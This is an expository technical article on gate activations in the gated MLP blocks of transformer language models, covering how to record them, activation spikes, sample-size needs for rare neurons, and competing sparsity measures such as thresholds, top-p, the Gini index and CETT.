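# Gate activations in the MLP blocks of language models: measuring their sparsity and judging what it shows

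## The gated MLP block and its neurons

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) by passing a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. Most of a model's weights are in the MLP blocks. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) puts the share at two thirds for a typical transformer of the time, and *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) puts it at more than 80% for newer models whose form of attention uses fewer weights.

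The hidden units of an MLP block are called neurons, and each block has thousands of them. In most current models, each neuron has a gate, a number computed at every token that scales the neuron's contribution there. When the gate is zero, the neuron contributes nothing at that token. Gate activations therefore seem to show directly which parts of a model are at work on a given text, but much of the difficulty in interpreting them is judging how far this is true.

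### The residual stream

Each token position has a vector that runs through the whole model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding. Each block reads from the stream by taking linear projections of it and writes to the stream by adding its output, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

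Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior, so no single coordinate of the stream is special. The hidden layer of an MLP block is different. A nonlinear function acts on each of its coordinates separately, so a rotation would change the result. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way. This makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron means anything, though it may not.

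### The block equations

The older, ungated block has two weight matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down f(W_up x)

Here x is the residual stream at one position after normalisation, a step that rescales the vector to a standard size. W_up maps x to a longer vector, typically four times as long, with one entry per neuron. The function f acts on each entry, and W_down maps the result back to the width of the stream. (Many models have no bias terms, and the equations here omit them.)

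The gated block adds a third matrix:

MLP(x) = W_down ( f(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The block projects x twice, passes one projection through f, and multiplies the two together before W_down maps the product back. Written neuron by neuron, the same equation is a sum:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) oᵢ

Neuron i has a gate vector gᵢ (row i of W_gate), an up vector uᵢ (row i of W_up) and an output vector oᵢ (column i of W_down). For a given input, the gate and up vectors determine a number that scales the output vector. The block's output is the sum of these scaled vectors over all neurons, so each neuron's contribution to the residual stream is well defined, whatever later layers do with it.

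The raw size of this product, the neuron's activation, can't be compared across neurons without accounting for the length of the output vector oᵢ. Doubling uᵢ and halving oᵢ leaves the model's computation unchanged but doubles every recorded activation of that neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both vectors also leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) account for length in one variant of their method in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, multiplying each activation by the length of its output vector.

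### Four numbers for each neuron

At each token, an analyst can record four quantities for a gated neuron. The gate pre-activation is the dot product of the normalised residual stream with the neuron's gate vector. Suppose it is 2. If f is SiLU, a smooth function described below, the gate value is f(2), or about 1.76. The up value is the dot product of the normalised residual stream with the up vector. Suppose it is 1.5. The neuron activation is the gate value times the up value, 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64, so the neuron adds 2.64 times its output vector to the residual stream.

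If the up value is −1.5 instead, the activation becomes −2.64. The gate value is unchanged, but the neuron now subtracts its output vector. The two cases look the same in a record of gate values alone.

Papers and code use conflicting names for these things. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for browsing the activations of gated neurons, largely follows the names in TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading a model's internal values. The table compares its names with those used by Guo and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Shazeer (2020), whose *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* brought gating into the transformer's MLP block.

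| Item | Gerstner and Schütze | Guo and colleagues | Shazeer | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate matrix | W_gate | Gate-Proj | W | W_K |
| up matrix | W_in | Up-Proj | V | W_G |
| output matrix | W_out | Down-Proj | W₂ | W_V |
| gate pre-activation | x_gate, `hook_pre` | xW⁽¹⁾ | xW | W_K x |
| gate value | Swish(x_gate), `swish` | σ(xW⁽¹⁾) | Swish(xW) | Swish(W_K x) |
| up value | x_in, `hook_pre_linear` | xW⁽²⁾ | xV | W_G x |
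| neuron activation | `hook_post` | intermediate activation, y | Swish(xW) ⊗ xV | (W_G x) ⊙ Swish(W_K x) |

Two of these names are easy to misread. Ye and colleagues use "gating matrix", W_G, for the matrix without the nonlinearity, which nearly everyone else calls the up or linear matrix. `hook_post` holds the value after the multiplication, but in ungated models "post" means "after the nonlinearity", so readers used to those models may mistake it for the gate value. It helps to check which row of the table each paper measured before comparing their sparsity figures.

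### ReLU, SiLU and GELU

The choice of f determines whether a gate can be exactly zero. The three functions that matter in practice all multiply the input t by a factor that lies between 0 and 1 and grows with t. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses this common form to treat them together.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) multiplies its input by 0 if the input is negative and by 1 if it is positive. SiLU (sigmoid linear unit) multiplies its input by the logistic function instead, so SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed it in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* for networks that learn to play Tetris and Atari games. SiLU is also commonly called Swish. GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) is t Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below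 t. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) derived it in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as the average output of a neuron that keeps its input t with probability Φ(t) and otherwise outputs zero.

For large positive inputs the three nearly coincide. Below zero they come apart, as direct calculation shows:

| Gate pre-activation | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.072 | −0.0001 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.238 | −0.046 |
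| −1.28 | 0 | −0.278 | −0.128 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.241 | −0.170 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.95 |

ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative pre-activation. SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 at a pre-activation near −1.28, as Elfwing and colleagues report, and rises towards zero without reaching it as the pre-activation becomes more negative. In exact arithmetic, SiLU equals zero only when the pre-activation is zero, which almost never happens, though computers round extremely small values to zero because of their limited precision. GELU has a shallower minimum, about −0.17 near −0.75, and approaches zero much faster.

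The share of gates at zero can therefore be measured directly in a ReLU model, but a SiLU or GELU model needs a threshold below which a gate's magnitude counts as negligible. The same threshold can give different results for the two functions. At a pre-activation of −4, a cutoff of 0.01 would count a GELU gate as off and a SiLU gate as on. The version of GELU also matters at this scale. Hendrycks and Gimpel's fast approximation, t / (1 + e^(−1.702t)), gives about −0.004 at −4, some 35 times the exact value.

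A negative gate value also reverses the sign of the neuron's contribution. At a pre-activation of −1.28 and an up value of 1.5, the neuron in the worked example has an activation of about −0.42, which is small compared with the 2.64 it had when its gate was wide open. With an up value of −10, however, its activation is about +2.78, so a neuron with a negative gate value can still make a large contribution. There is some experimental evidence that trained models use negative gate values.

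### How gated blocks replaced ungated ones

Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in convolutional language models. Shazeer put several variants into the MLP blocks of T5 and compared them with ungated blocks. A gated block has three matrices instead of two, so he cut the number of neurons per block by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count and computation equal. The variants are named after f, which is ReLU in ReGLU, GELU in GEGLU and SiLU in SwiGLU. A "bilinear" variant has no nonlinear function and just multiplies the two projections.

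After 524,288 training steps, the ungated ReLU model had a log-perplexity of 1.677 on held-out text (lower is better). SwiGLU reached 1.636 and GEGLU 1.633. The bilinear block reached 1.648, about two thirds of GEGLU's gain over the ungated model, which suggests that the multiplication contributed more to the gain than the shape of f. ReGLU, the variant that keeps exact zeros, reached 1.645. The gap between ReGLU and SwiGLU is about as large as the run-to-run variation that Shazeer measured for SwiGLU in shorter training runs, and he trained each variant only once at full length. So these figures give no strong reason to prefer a smooth gate to a ReLU gate.

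Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains and credited them to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons for them as poorly understood.

The field nevertheless settled on smooth gates. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites the Qwen3 report for the use of SwiGLU in that family's dense models, which don't divide the MLP block among separate experts. Of the twelve open models that Gerstner and Schütze examined in 2025, drawn from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, ten use SwiGLU and the two Gemma models use a GELU gate. ReLU gates are the easiest to count, but they are rare, and most models that have them are not widely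 used. To test one, Guo and colleagues used ReluLLaMA, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with a ReLU gate in place of the original.

### Neurons as keys and values

The sum over neurons can be compared to a lookup table. Geva and colleagues treat the vector on a neuron's input side as a key, which the block compares with the current input, and the output vector as the value retrieved. The activation is the weight on that value, and the block's output is the weighted sum of all its values.

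They tested the idea on a 16-layer ungated ReLU model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 passages from the training text with the highest activations and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often involved a shared topic. The researchers also projected each value onto the vocabulary to see which next token it favoured most. In the upper layers, that token matched the one that actually followed the neuron's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, a low rate but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

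The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so neurons and patterns did not match one to one. The students also saw only each neuron's strongest activations, which may not resemble its ordinary ones. In at least about 68% of the sampled cases, the top token of a layer's output was not the top token of any single value in that layer, so the values acted in combination.

Ye and colleagues apply the view to SwiGLU models, treating the neuron activation as the weight on the value. The analogy is looser in these models because the key is a pair of vectors and the weight can be negative as well as positive, whereas in a ReLU model it can't fall below zero. A match can therefore subtract the value as well as add it.

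A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The term describes this behavior without explaining its cause.

In superposition, a model represents more concepts than a space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly instead of being exactly perpendicular. This is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, because when there are more concepts than neurons, some neuron must represent several. Superposition and polysemanticity are not synonyms, a distinction stated in the title of the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

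### Three questions about an active neuron

Given a rule for what counts as on, an analyst can tell from a recorded activation of 2.64 whether the neuron is on. Whether the neuron affects the model's output at that token also depends on the length and direction of its output vector, what the other neurons add, and what later layers do with the sum. The analyst cannot tell what the neuron stands for from a single token, however large the activation.

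## Recording gate activations over a body of text

Analysts can learn little about a neuron from its activation at one token, so they run a model over millions of tokens and collect statistics. They choose a model and a text, decide which of the four quantities to record, find where the code computes them, and decide what to save. Most of these choices affect the measured sparsity, and changing one later usually means running the model again.

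### Model, text and quantities

Dense models are the simplest to record because every neuron processes every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few experts, so the router partly determines how often a neuron is active. Gerstner and Schütze note that GLUScope can't directly handle mixture-of-experts models.

Knowing what the model was trained on also helps. Gerstner and Schütze ran GLUScope on OLMo-7B-0424 because its training corpus, Dolma, is public, and they sampled their text from it. For most open-weight models the training text is not public, so the analyst has to find a substitute. If the substitute contains only English encyclopedia articles, a neuron that responds to Python code will look dead.

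An average over all neurons can hide this problem. Mu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models*, recorded Qwen-14B while it translated from German. About 28.7% of its gate values were above zero when it translated into English and 27.7% when it translated into French. Individual neurons could still differ greatly between the two tasks, even with averages this close.

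Of the four quantities, the gate value is the easiest to record if the analyst wants only one number per neuron, but it leaves out the size and sign of the up value. The neuron activation reaches the output, so it is the better single choice for studying what the block writes. But it is a product, so a small value can come from either a nearly closed gate or a small up value.

Recording the gate pre-activation and the up value, both with their signs, is enough to calculate the gate value and its product with the up value. The pre-activation is preferable to the gate value because SiLU is not one-to-one below zero, so the pre-activation can't always be recovered from the gate value. For example, pre-activations of −0.75 and −2 both give a gate value of about −0.24.

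### Reading the values from the code

Analysts usually read these numbers with hooks, small functions that the software runs whenever it computes a chosen value. TransformerLens provides named hooks for the gate pre-activation, the up value and the neuron activation. It has no hook for the gate value, so the analyst computes it by applying f to the pre-activation. In the standard Hugging Face code for Llama models, the three matrices are modules called `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and `down_proj`. A hook on the output of `gate_proj` gives the gate pre-activation, one on the output of `up_proj` gives the up value, and one on the input of `down_proj` gives the neuron activation. Some other implementations store the gate and up matrices as one matrix, so the analyst has to check which half is the gate matrix.

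Checking a few tokens catches most mistakes. At each token, f applied to the recorded pre-activation, multiplied by the recorded up value, should match the recorded neuron activation. It will not match if the gate and up matrices are swapped.

The sign of a neuron's up value also needs a convention, because negating both its up and output vectors leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Without one, a positive up value has no fixed meaning across neurons. Before counting, one remedy is to negate both vectors in every neuron whose gate and up vectors have a negative dot product.

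### What to keep

Storing every value is impractical. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total. For 20 million tokens, at two bytes per value, the raw record of one quantity takes

458,752 × 20,000,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 18 terabytes.

Recording both the pre-activation and the up value doubles this to about 37 terabytes.

The remedy is to update summaries as the model runs and then discard the values. For each neuron, the program can keep:

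- a count of the tokens that satisfy each rule, such as "gate pre-activation above zero"
- a running sum, from which the mean follows
- a histogram
- the k largest values, with the places in the text where they occurred

The size of such a summary doesn't depend on the length of the text. A histogram with 100 bins for each neuron of Llama-3-8B takes about 180 megabytes at four bytes per bin. The bins should be wider farther from zero, because the same histogram may have to separate 0.01 from 0.02 and also include a value of 900.

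Number formats can corrupt these summaries without warning. A counter in bfloat16, a two-byte format common in language models, stops growing at 256 because 257 has no exact representation and rounds back down. Even a four-byte floating-point counter stops at about 16.8 million, which is less than the 20 million tokens in this example. Counts should therefore be integers, and sums need more precision than the activations.

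Summaries also lose the relation between quantities. For example, the mean gate value and the mean up value do not determine the mean of their product. Counting the four sign combinations or keeping a two-dimensional histogram recovers some of this relation. Saving the raw pre-activations and up values for a random sample of tokens is also worthwhile, because the analyst can later apply any threshold to them without running the model again. For 20,000 tokens of Llama-3-8B, these values take about 37 gigabytes.

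### Two published recordings

The Dolma sample used for GLUScope has just over 20 million tokens in 45,734 texts. Gerstner and Schütze cut each text off at 1,024 tokens and put an end-of-text token at the front as a start marker. They then ran OLMo-7B-0424 over the sample and sorted each neuron's activations by the signs of its gate pre-activation and up value. For each of the four sign combinations, they recorded how often it occurred, the average of each of the four quantities, and the 16 most extreme values of each quantity, with pointers to the texts. A text can appear only once in a list, so one repetitive document cannot fill it.

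This gives each neuron 16 lists of 16 entries. If a value and its pointer together take eight bytes, the same lists for every neuron of Llama-3-8B would take about 0.94 gigabytes, as much as the raw record of one quantity for a single text of 1,024 tokens.

The result is a public dataset covering every neuron of the model and a website displaying a few of them. A user can add a page for another neuron in under a minute without running the model again. The dataset can also be used to compute statistics over the whole model. For example, adding the frequencies of the two combinations with a positive gate gives the activation frequency under the rule "pre-activation above zero". Separate lists for each combination matter because a neuron's most extreme activations may all fall under one or two combinations. This happens with neuron 31.9634, whose most interpretable activations are among the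 weaker ones.

A public dataset of top examples for Llama-3-8B uses text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because its makers had no access to the model's training text. They fed the model 4 million random segments of 128 tokens and kept, for each neuron, the 32 segments with the highest activation at one fixed position near the 96th token. Every example therefore has a reasonable amount of preceding context.

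| | GLUScope | Llama-3-8B dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Dolma, the model's own training corpus | FineWeb-Edu |
| Tokens processed | just over 20 million | about 512 million |
| Top lists per neuron | 16, by quantity and sign combination | 1 |
| Entries per list | 16 | 32 |
| Other statistics | sign counts and averages | none |
| Time on one A100 GPU | about five days | about 12 hours |

The Llama recording processed about 25 times as much text in a tenth of the time. This suggests that bookkeeping took most of GLUScope's five days, and Gerstner and Schütze say their code could probably be more efficient. The Llama recording is much less informative, though, since it has no frequencies or large negative values. Its documentation defines a neuron's activation as the output of the activation function, which in a gated block would be the gate value, and does not mention the up value. It is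 therefore worth checking the code before using the dataset to study what a neuron writes.

### Activation spikes

A few tokens produce activations so large that they can dominate a neuron's statistics. In *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) ran 512 samples of web text through a range of models and recorded the largest input to each weight matrix. In the gated models, which included Llama 2 and 3, Mistral and Gemma, the inputs to the down matrix (the neuron activations) were extremely large in a few early and late layers. These spikes occurred at a couple of tokens per sequence, such as the start token, a newline or an apostrophe. Except at the start token, a spike appeared only the first time its token occurred in the sequence.

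These spikes are closely related to the "massive activations" that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found in the residual stream. They count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one case in Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median 0.2. The affected tokens depend on the model:

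- In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has massive activations.
- In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or newline has them too.
- In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, so do other delimiters and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how the two phenomena are connected. One or two early MLP blocks write huge values into the residual stream, where they persist until late blocks write nearly equal values of the opposite sign. The table converts the paper's block numbers to layers, counting from 1 (most code counts from 0).

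| Model | Layers | MLP blocks that create the spikes | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | layer 2 | MLP in layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | layer 4 | MLP in 39, attention in 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | layers 4 and 5 | MLP in 27, attention in 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | layer 5 | MLP in 45, 46 and 47, attention in 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | layer 7 | MLP in 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | layer 7 | attention in 40 |

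In the MLP blocks responsible, the input to the gate's SiLU is so large and positive at these tokens that SiLU returns it almost unchanged. The gate and up vectors of the neurons involved also lie almost along the same line. When the residual stream points in that direction, its dot products with the two vectors grow together, and the neuron's activation is roughly their product. If both dot products have a magnitude of 30, the activation has a magnitude of about 900.

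Almost any token reaches this direction when it comes first in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, 98.4% to 99.9% of them spiked, depending on the model.

Researchers disagree about how much gating contributes to unusually large activations, partly because they measure in different places. Yang and colleagues found large residual-stream values in both gated and ungated models, but large neuron activations only in gated ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different MLP blocks. The largest residual-stream value was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with an ungated GELU block, so spikes in the residual stream don't require gating. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) also reports spikes in both kinds of model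 and traces them to the up-projection of the MLP block.

Some models have no such spikes, and in others the spikes depend on how the analyst prepares the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found no massive activations in OLMo-2-1124-7B, and found them in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the text began with the start token. Leaving the token out is a poor remedy, because it raised the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of every Gemma model. As Gerstner and Schütze mention, TransformerLens normally adds a start token and Hugging Face code does not always do so, so the same analysis can give different results in the two libraries.

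One spike per text can distort a neuron's average activation. GLUScope's texts have about 437 tokens on average. If a neuron has an activation of 900 at the start of each text of that length and 0.1 everywhere else, its mean is about 2.2, more than 20 times its usual value. Spikes can also distort the list of a neuron's top activations. If every text begins with the same token, the neuron's activation there is identical in every text, since no context precedes it. If that value is the neuron's largest, the start token fills the entire list.

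Spikes also cause errors when activations are stored at low precision. Quantization stores values as small integers on a shared scale, and a spike stretches that scale until ordinary activations round to almost zero. When Yang and colleagues quantized only the inputs to the four most affected matrices of Mistral 7B, perplexity rose from 8.35 to 69.45. Doing the same for four matrices with moderate inputs made no difference. In the Gemma 3 models, residual-stream values exceeded the largest number float16 can hold, about 65,500, so Owen and colleagues had to use four-byte numbers.

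The spikes can be essential to a model's performance, so they shouldn't be discarded as noise. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set just four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, the model's perplexity became infinite. When they set them to their average values instead, it stayed at 5.47. The model depends on these values, but they are nearly the same whatever the text, so they carry almost no information about it. Their importance varies by model. In Owen and colleagues' tests, setting massive activations to zero barely affected Gemma-3-12B, raising its perplexity from 5.49 to 5.52.

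It therefore makes sense to summarize spike tokens separately. The first position is easy to separate, but finding the others requires a test, because Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. The analyst can apply the criterion of Sun, Chen and colleagues to the residual stream in a middle layer, then separate the flagged tokens in every layer. Testing each layer by itself would miss the neurons that create the spikes, because the residual stream does not yet contain the spikes when it enters their block.

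Yang and colleagues put a short prefix in front of the text to trigger the spikes early, after which later tokens no longer produced them. For Llama 2 7B, the prefix is the start token, the word "all" and a full stop. It lowered the quantized model's perplexity from 8.63 to 5.76, compared with 5.27 without quantization. An analyst could use the same prefix and leave its positions out of the record, though the text after it would then have a slightly unnatural context.

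### Padding, prompts and generated text

To process several texts at once, software usually extends the shorter ones with padding tokens. The model computes activations for these tokens too, and a hook records those activations unless the program masks them out. Including them can cause a large error. If every GLUScope text were padded to 1,024 tokens, about 57% of the recorded positions would be padding.

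With a chat model, the analyst also has to decide whether to record the prompt, the model's answer or both. Mu and colleagues counted only output tokens. They were comparing translation prompts, some of which gave the source sentence in as many as six languages, and these long prompts would have dominated a combined count because the answers were short. The differences between prompts were small. Adding five worked examples changed the share of positive gates from 28.7% to 28.5% in German-to-English translation, and a change in the mix of prompt and output tokens could easily produce a shift of that size.

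They also argue that only the activations at output tokens contribute directly to the answer. This is true of the direct effect, but neurons active on the prompt can still affect the answer, because attention carries information from the prompt to later positions. A count that starts at the first generated token also leaves out the prediction of that token, which the model makes at the last position of the prompt.

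### How much text a rare neuron needs

If a neuron fires on a fraction p of tokens, and firings are independent, the chance of seeing it fire at least once in n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a neuron that fires once in a million tokens, this reaches 95% at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million tokens.

If a neuron fires on a fraction p of tokens, an analyst needs about 3/p tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. If a neuron never fires in 20 million tokens, the analyst can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that it fires less than about once in 6.7 million tokens. This means the number of neurons counted as dead depends on the size of the sample.

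Seeing a neuron fire once also isn't enough to know what it does. If a neuron fires once in a million tokens, filling a list of 16 examples with 95% probability takes about 23 million tokens, slightly more than GLUScope used. Estimating its frequency to within about 10% takes around 100 firings, or 100 million tokens. In the Llama-3-8B dataset, only one position in each of the 4 million segments could enter a neuron's list, so about four of this neuron's 32 examples would be real firings. The other 28 would show passages to which it hardly responded.

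Assuming that firings are independent is optimistic, because a neuron that responds to a rare topic may fire many times in one document and never in the next thousand. Suppose its firings come in bursts of 20, each within a single text. If it still fires on one token in a million overall, the analyst needs about 60 million tokens, instead of 3 million, for a 95% chance of seeing it fire, and a sample of 20 million misses it about 37% of the time. Sampling short excerpts from many documents finds such neurons more reliably than sampling long excerpts from a few, but the sample then contains more start tokens and the model has less context for each token.

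## Turning activations into a sparsity figure

A recording holds thousands of values for every token and layer. A sparsity figure reduces them to one number, and researchers compute that number in ways that can disagree widely about the same values. Suppose a block has only eight neurons, and their activations at one token are

(4, −2, 0.6, −0.3, 0.05, −0.03, 0.01, −0.01).

The table applies the common measures to this vector. "Magnitude" means a value without its sign.

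| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exact zeros | share of entries equal to zero | 0% |
| threshold | share of entries with a magnitude below ε | 50% at ε = 0.1 |
| top-k | share dropped when only the k largest magnitudes stay | 75% at k = 2 |
| top-p | share dropped when only the fewest entries holding a fraction p of the summed magnitudes stay | 62.5% at p = 0.9 |
| squared norm | the same, with squares in place of magnitudes | 75% at 95% |
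| max-p | share of entries with a magnitude below p times the largest | 62.5% at p = 0.1 |
| participation ratio | square of the summed magnitudes, divided by the sum of squares | 2.4 of 8 |

### Zeros and thresholds

The share of exact zeros is the share of neurons that a computer could skip at this token without changing the block's output. In a ReLU-gated block, this share is almost the same for gate values and neuron activations, because the up value is rarely exactly zero. In a SiLU or GELU model, the share is close to 0%.

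Sparsity can be measured as the share of values whose magnitude is below a chosen threshold. For the worked vector, that share is 25% at a threshold of 0.02, 50% at 0.1 and 75% at 1. The threshold has to apply to magnitudes. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) point out that some rules designed for ReLU compare the signed value with the threshold, which gives wrong results for functions with sizeable negative outputs, such as SiLU. With a signed threshold of 0.1, the worked vector would be 75% sparse, but the values counted as negligible would include −2, the second largest in magnitude.

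The result also depends on the scale of the values. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria. One criterion is that multiplying every entry by the same constant should leave the sparsity unchanged. The threshold count fails this criterion, although the count of exact zeros meets it. With a threshold of 0.1, the worked vector would be 0% sparse if its entries were 100 times larger and 100% sparse if they were 100 times smaller.

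### Keeping the largest values

Top-k is insensitive to scale, but the analyst sets the sparsity in advance by choosing k. Keeping two entries of eight gives 75% sparsity whatever the entries are. Top-k is a way to impose sparsity on a model, for instance to see how the model performs when every layer keeps the same number of neurons. A threshold tuned separately in each layer until a chosen share of values falls below it also imposes a sparsity chosen in advance.

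Top-p lets the number of kept entries vary. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, define it as keeping the fewest entries whose magnitudes sum to at least a fraction p of the total. The magnitudes in the worked vector sum to 7, so at p = 0.9 the kept entries must sum to at least 6.3. The two largest sum to 6 and the three largest to 6.6, so top-p keeps three entries and drops five, which gives a sparsity of 62.5%. The sparsity is 87.5% at p = 0.5 and 37.5% at p = 0.99.

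Squaring the values first gives large entries more weight. The squares sum to about 20.45, and the two largest entries account for 20 of that, or 97.8%, so those two are enough to hold 95% of the squared norm. Szatkowski and colleagues treat both rules as part of one family that raises each magnitude to a power before applying top-p. With p fixed at 0.9, the worked vector is 37.5% sparse at a power of 0.5, 62.5% at a power of 1 and 75% at a power of 2.

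These differences matter less when measuring how many activations a model can do without. Szatkowski and colleagues removed activations under several of these rules and plotted accuracy against the resulting sparsity. Top-p and top-k gave very similar curves, as did top-p with different powers, but max-p did worse in some settings. The curves are used to find critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its performance. Finding it requires running the model with activations removed. A single figure computed from recorded activations isn't checked against performance in this way, so "62.5% sparse by top-p" means little without the value of p.

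A single very large entry can also distort measures that compare entries with one another. If the 4 in the worked vector were 900, top-p at 0.9 would keep only that entry and the sparsity would rise to 87.5%, even though the other seven neurons had not changed. A threshold of 0.1 would still give 50%. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute a few unusually high gate sparsities in Gemma3-27B to massive activations. They add that top-p can drop some entries even at p = 1, because rounding can make the smallest entries contribute nothing to the total.

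### Measures without a cutoff

The participation ratio needs no parameter. For the worked vector it is 7² / 20.45, or about 2.4. When m entries are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly m, so it works as an effective number of active neurons. Dividing it by the number of entries gives a share, which is 30% here. Some authors use the same name for a version with higher powers, the square of the summed squares divided by the sum of fourth powers. That version gives only 1.5 for this vector, so a reported participation ratio should include its formula.

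Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, as the only one of their fifteen measures to meet all six criteria. With the magnitudes c₁ to c_N sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ / Σⱼ cⱼ) (N − k + ½) / N.

The Gini index is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and approaches 1 when only one entry is nonzero. For the worked vector, it is 0.71. One reason given for favouring it is that changes among the small entries still affect it. This suits signal processing, but someone who wants to know which neurons matter may prefer a measure that ignores a change from 0.01 to 0.02.

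Effective rank, which appears in the same literature, measures the effective number of independent patterns in a table of activations, not the table's sparsity. The table has one row per token and one column per neuron. Szatkowski and colleagues compute effective rank from the table's singular values, which give the strength of each pattern. They divide the singular values by their sum, take the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, and raise e to that power. A single vector has only one pattern, so its effective rank is 1 however sparse it is.

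Sparser activations can have a higher effective rank than denser ones. Suppose four tokens each activate a different one of four neurons, all equally strongly. Each token's activations are 75% sparse, yet the effective rank is 4, the highest possible. If all four tokens activate all four neurons equally, the sparsity is 0% and the effective rank is 1. A low effective rank means that activations at different tokens are combinations of a few patterns, each of which may involve every neuron. In the models that Szatkowski and colleagues tested, gate values and neuron activations had similar effective ranks, although the models tolerated removing fewer gate values than neuron activations.

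### Why one threshold fails across layers

Because thresholds are sensitive to scale, applying the same one to a whole model is a problem. In *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 131,000 tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a neuron as inactive when the vector it added to the residual stream was shorter than a threshold shared by all layers. At their preferred setting, average sparsity was 57% for Llama 2 and 67% for Llama 3. But sparsity fell steadily with depth, from over 99% in the first layer to slightly over 10% in the last.

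A layer whose neurons all write short vectors comes out as sparse even if they contribute equally, so this result doesn't show that almost nothing happens in the first layer. The size of a vector also has to be judged against the residual stream, because later blocks normalise the stream before reading from it. A short vector added to a small stream can therefore matter as much as a long one added to a large stream. Ma and colleagues concluded against using a universal threshold.

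A threshold for each layer solves this if the rule for setting it is the same everywhere. One such rule is CETT, for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". The analyst removes the neurons that write the shortest vectors, adds up what they would have written, and divides the length of that sum by the length of the block's full output. The analyst then sets each layer's threshold where this error reaches a chosen value, such as 0.2. If the output vectors were perpendicular and of equal length, an error of 0.2 would mean losing 4% of the squared norm (0.2² = 0.04), and the worked vector would be 75% sparse. A block has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so real output vectors overlap, and the removed contributions can partly cancel or reinforce one another.

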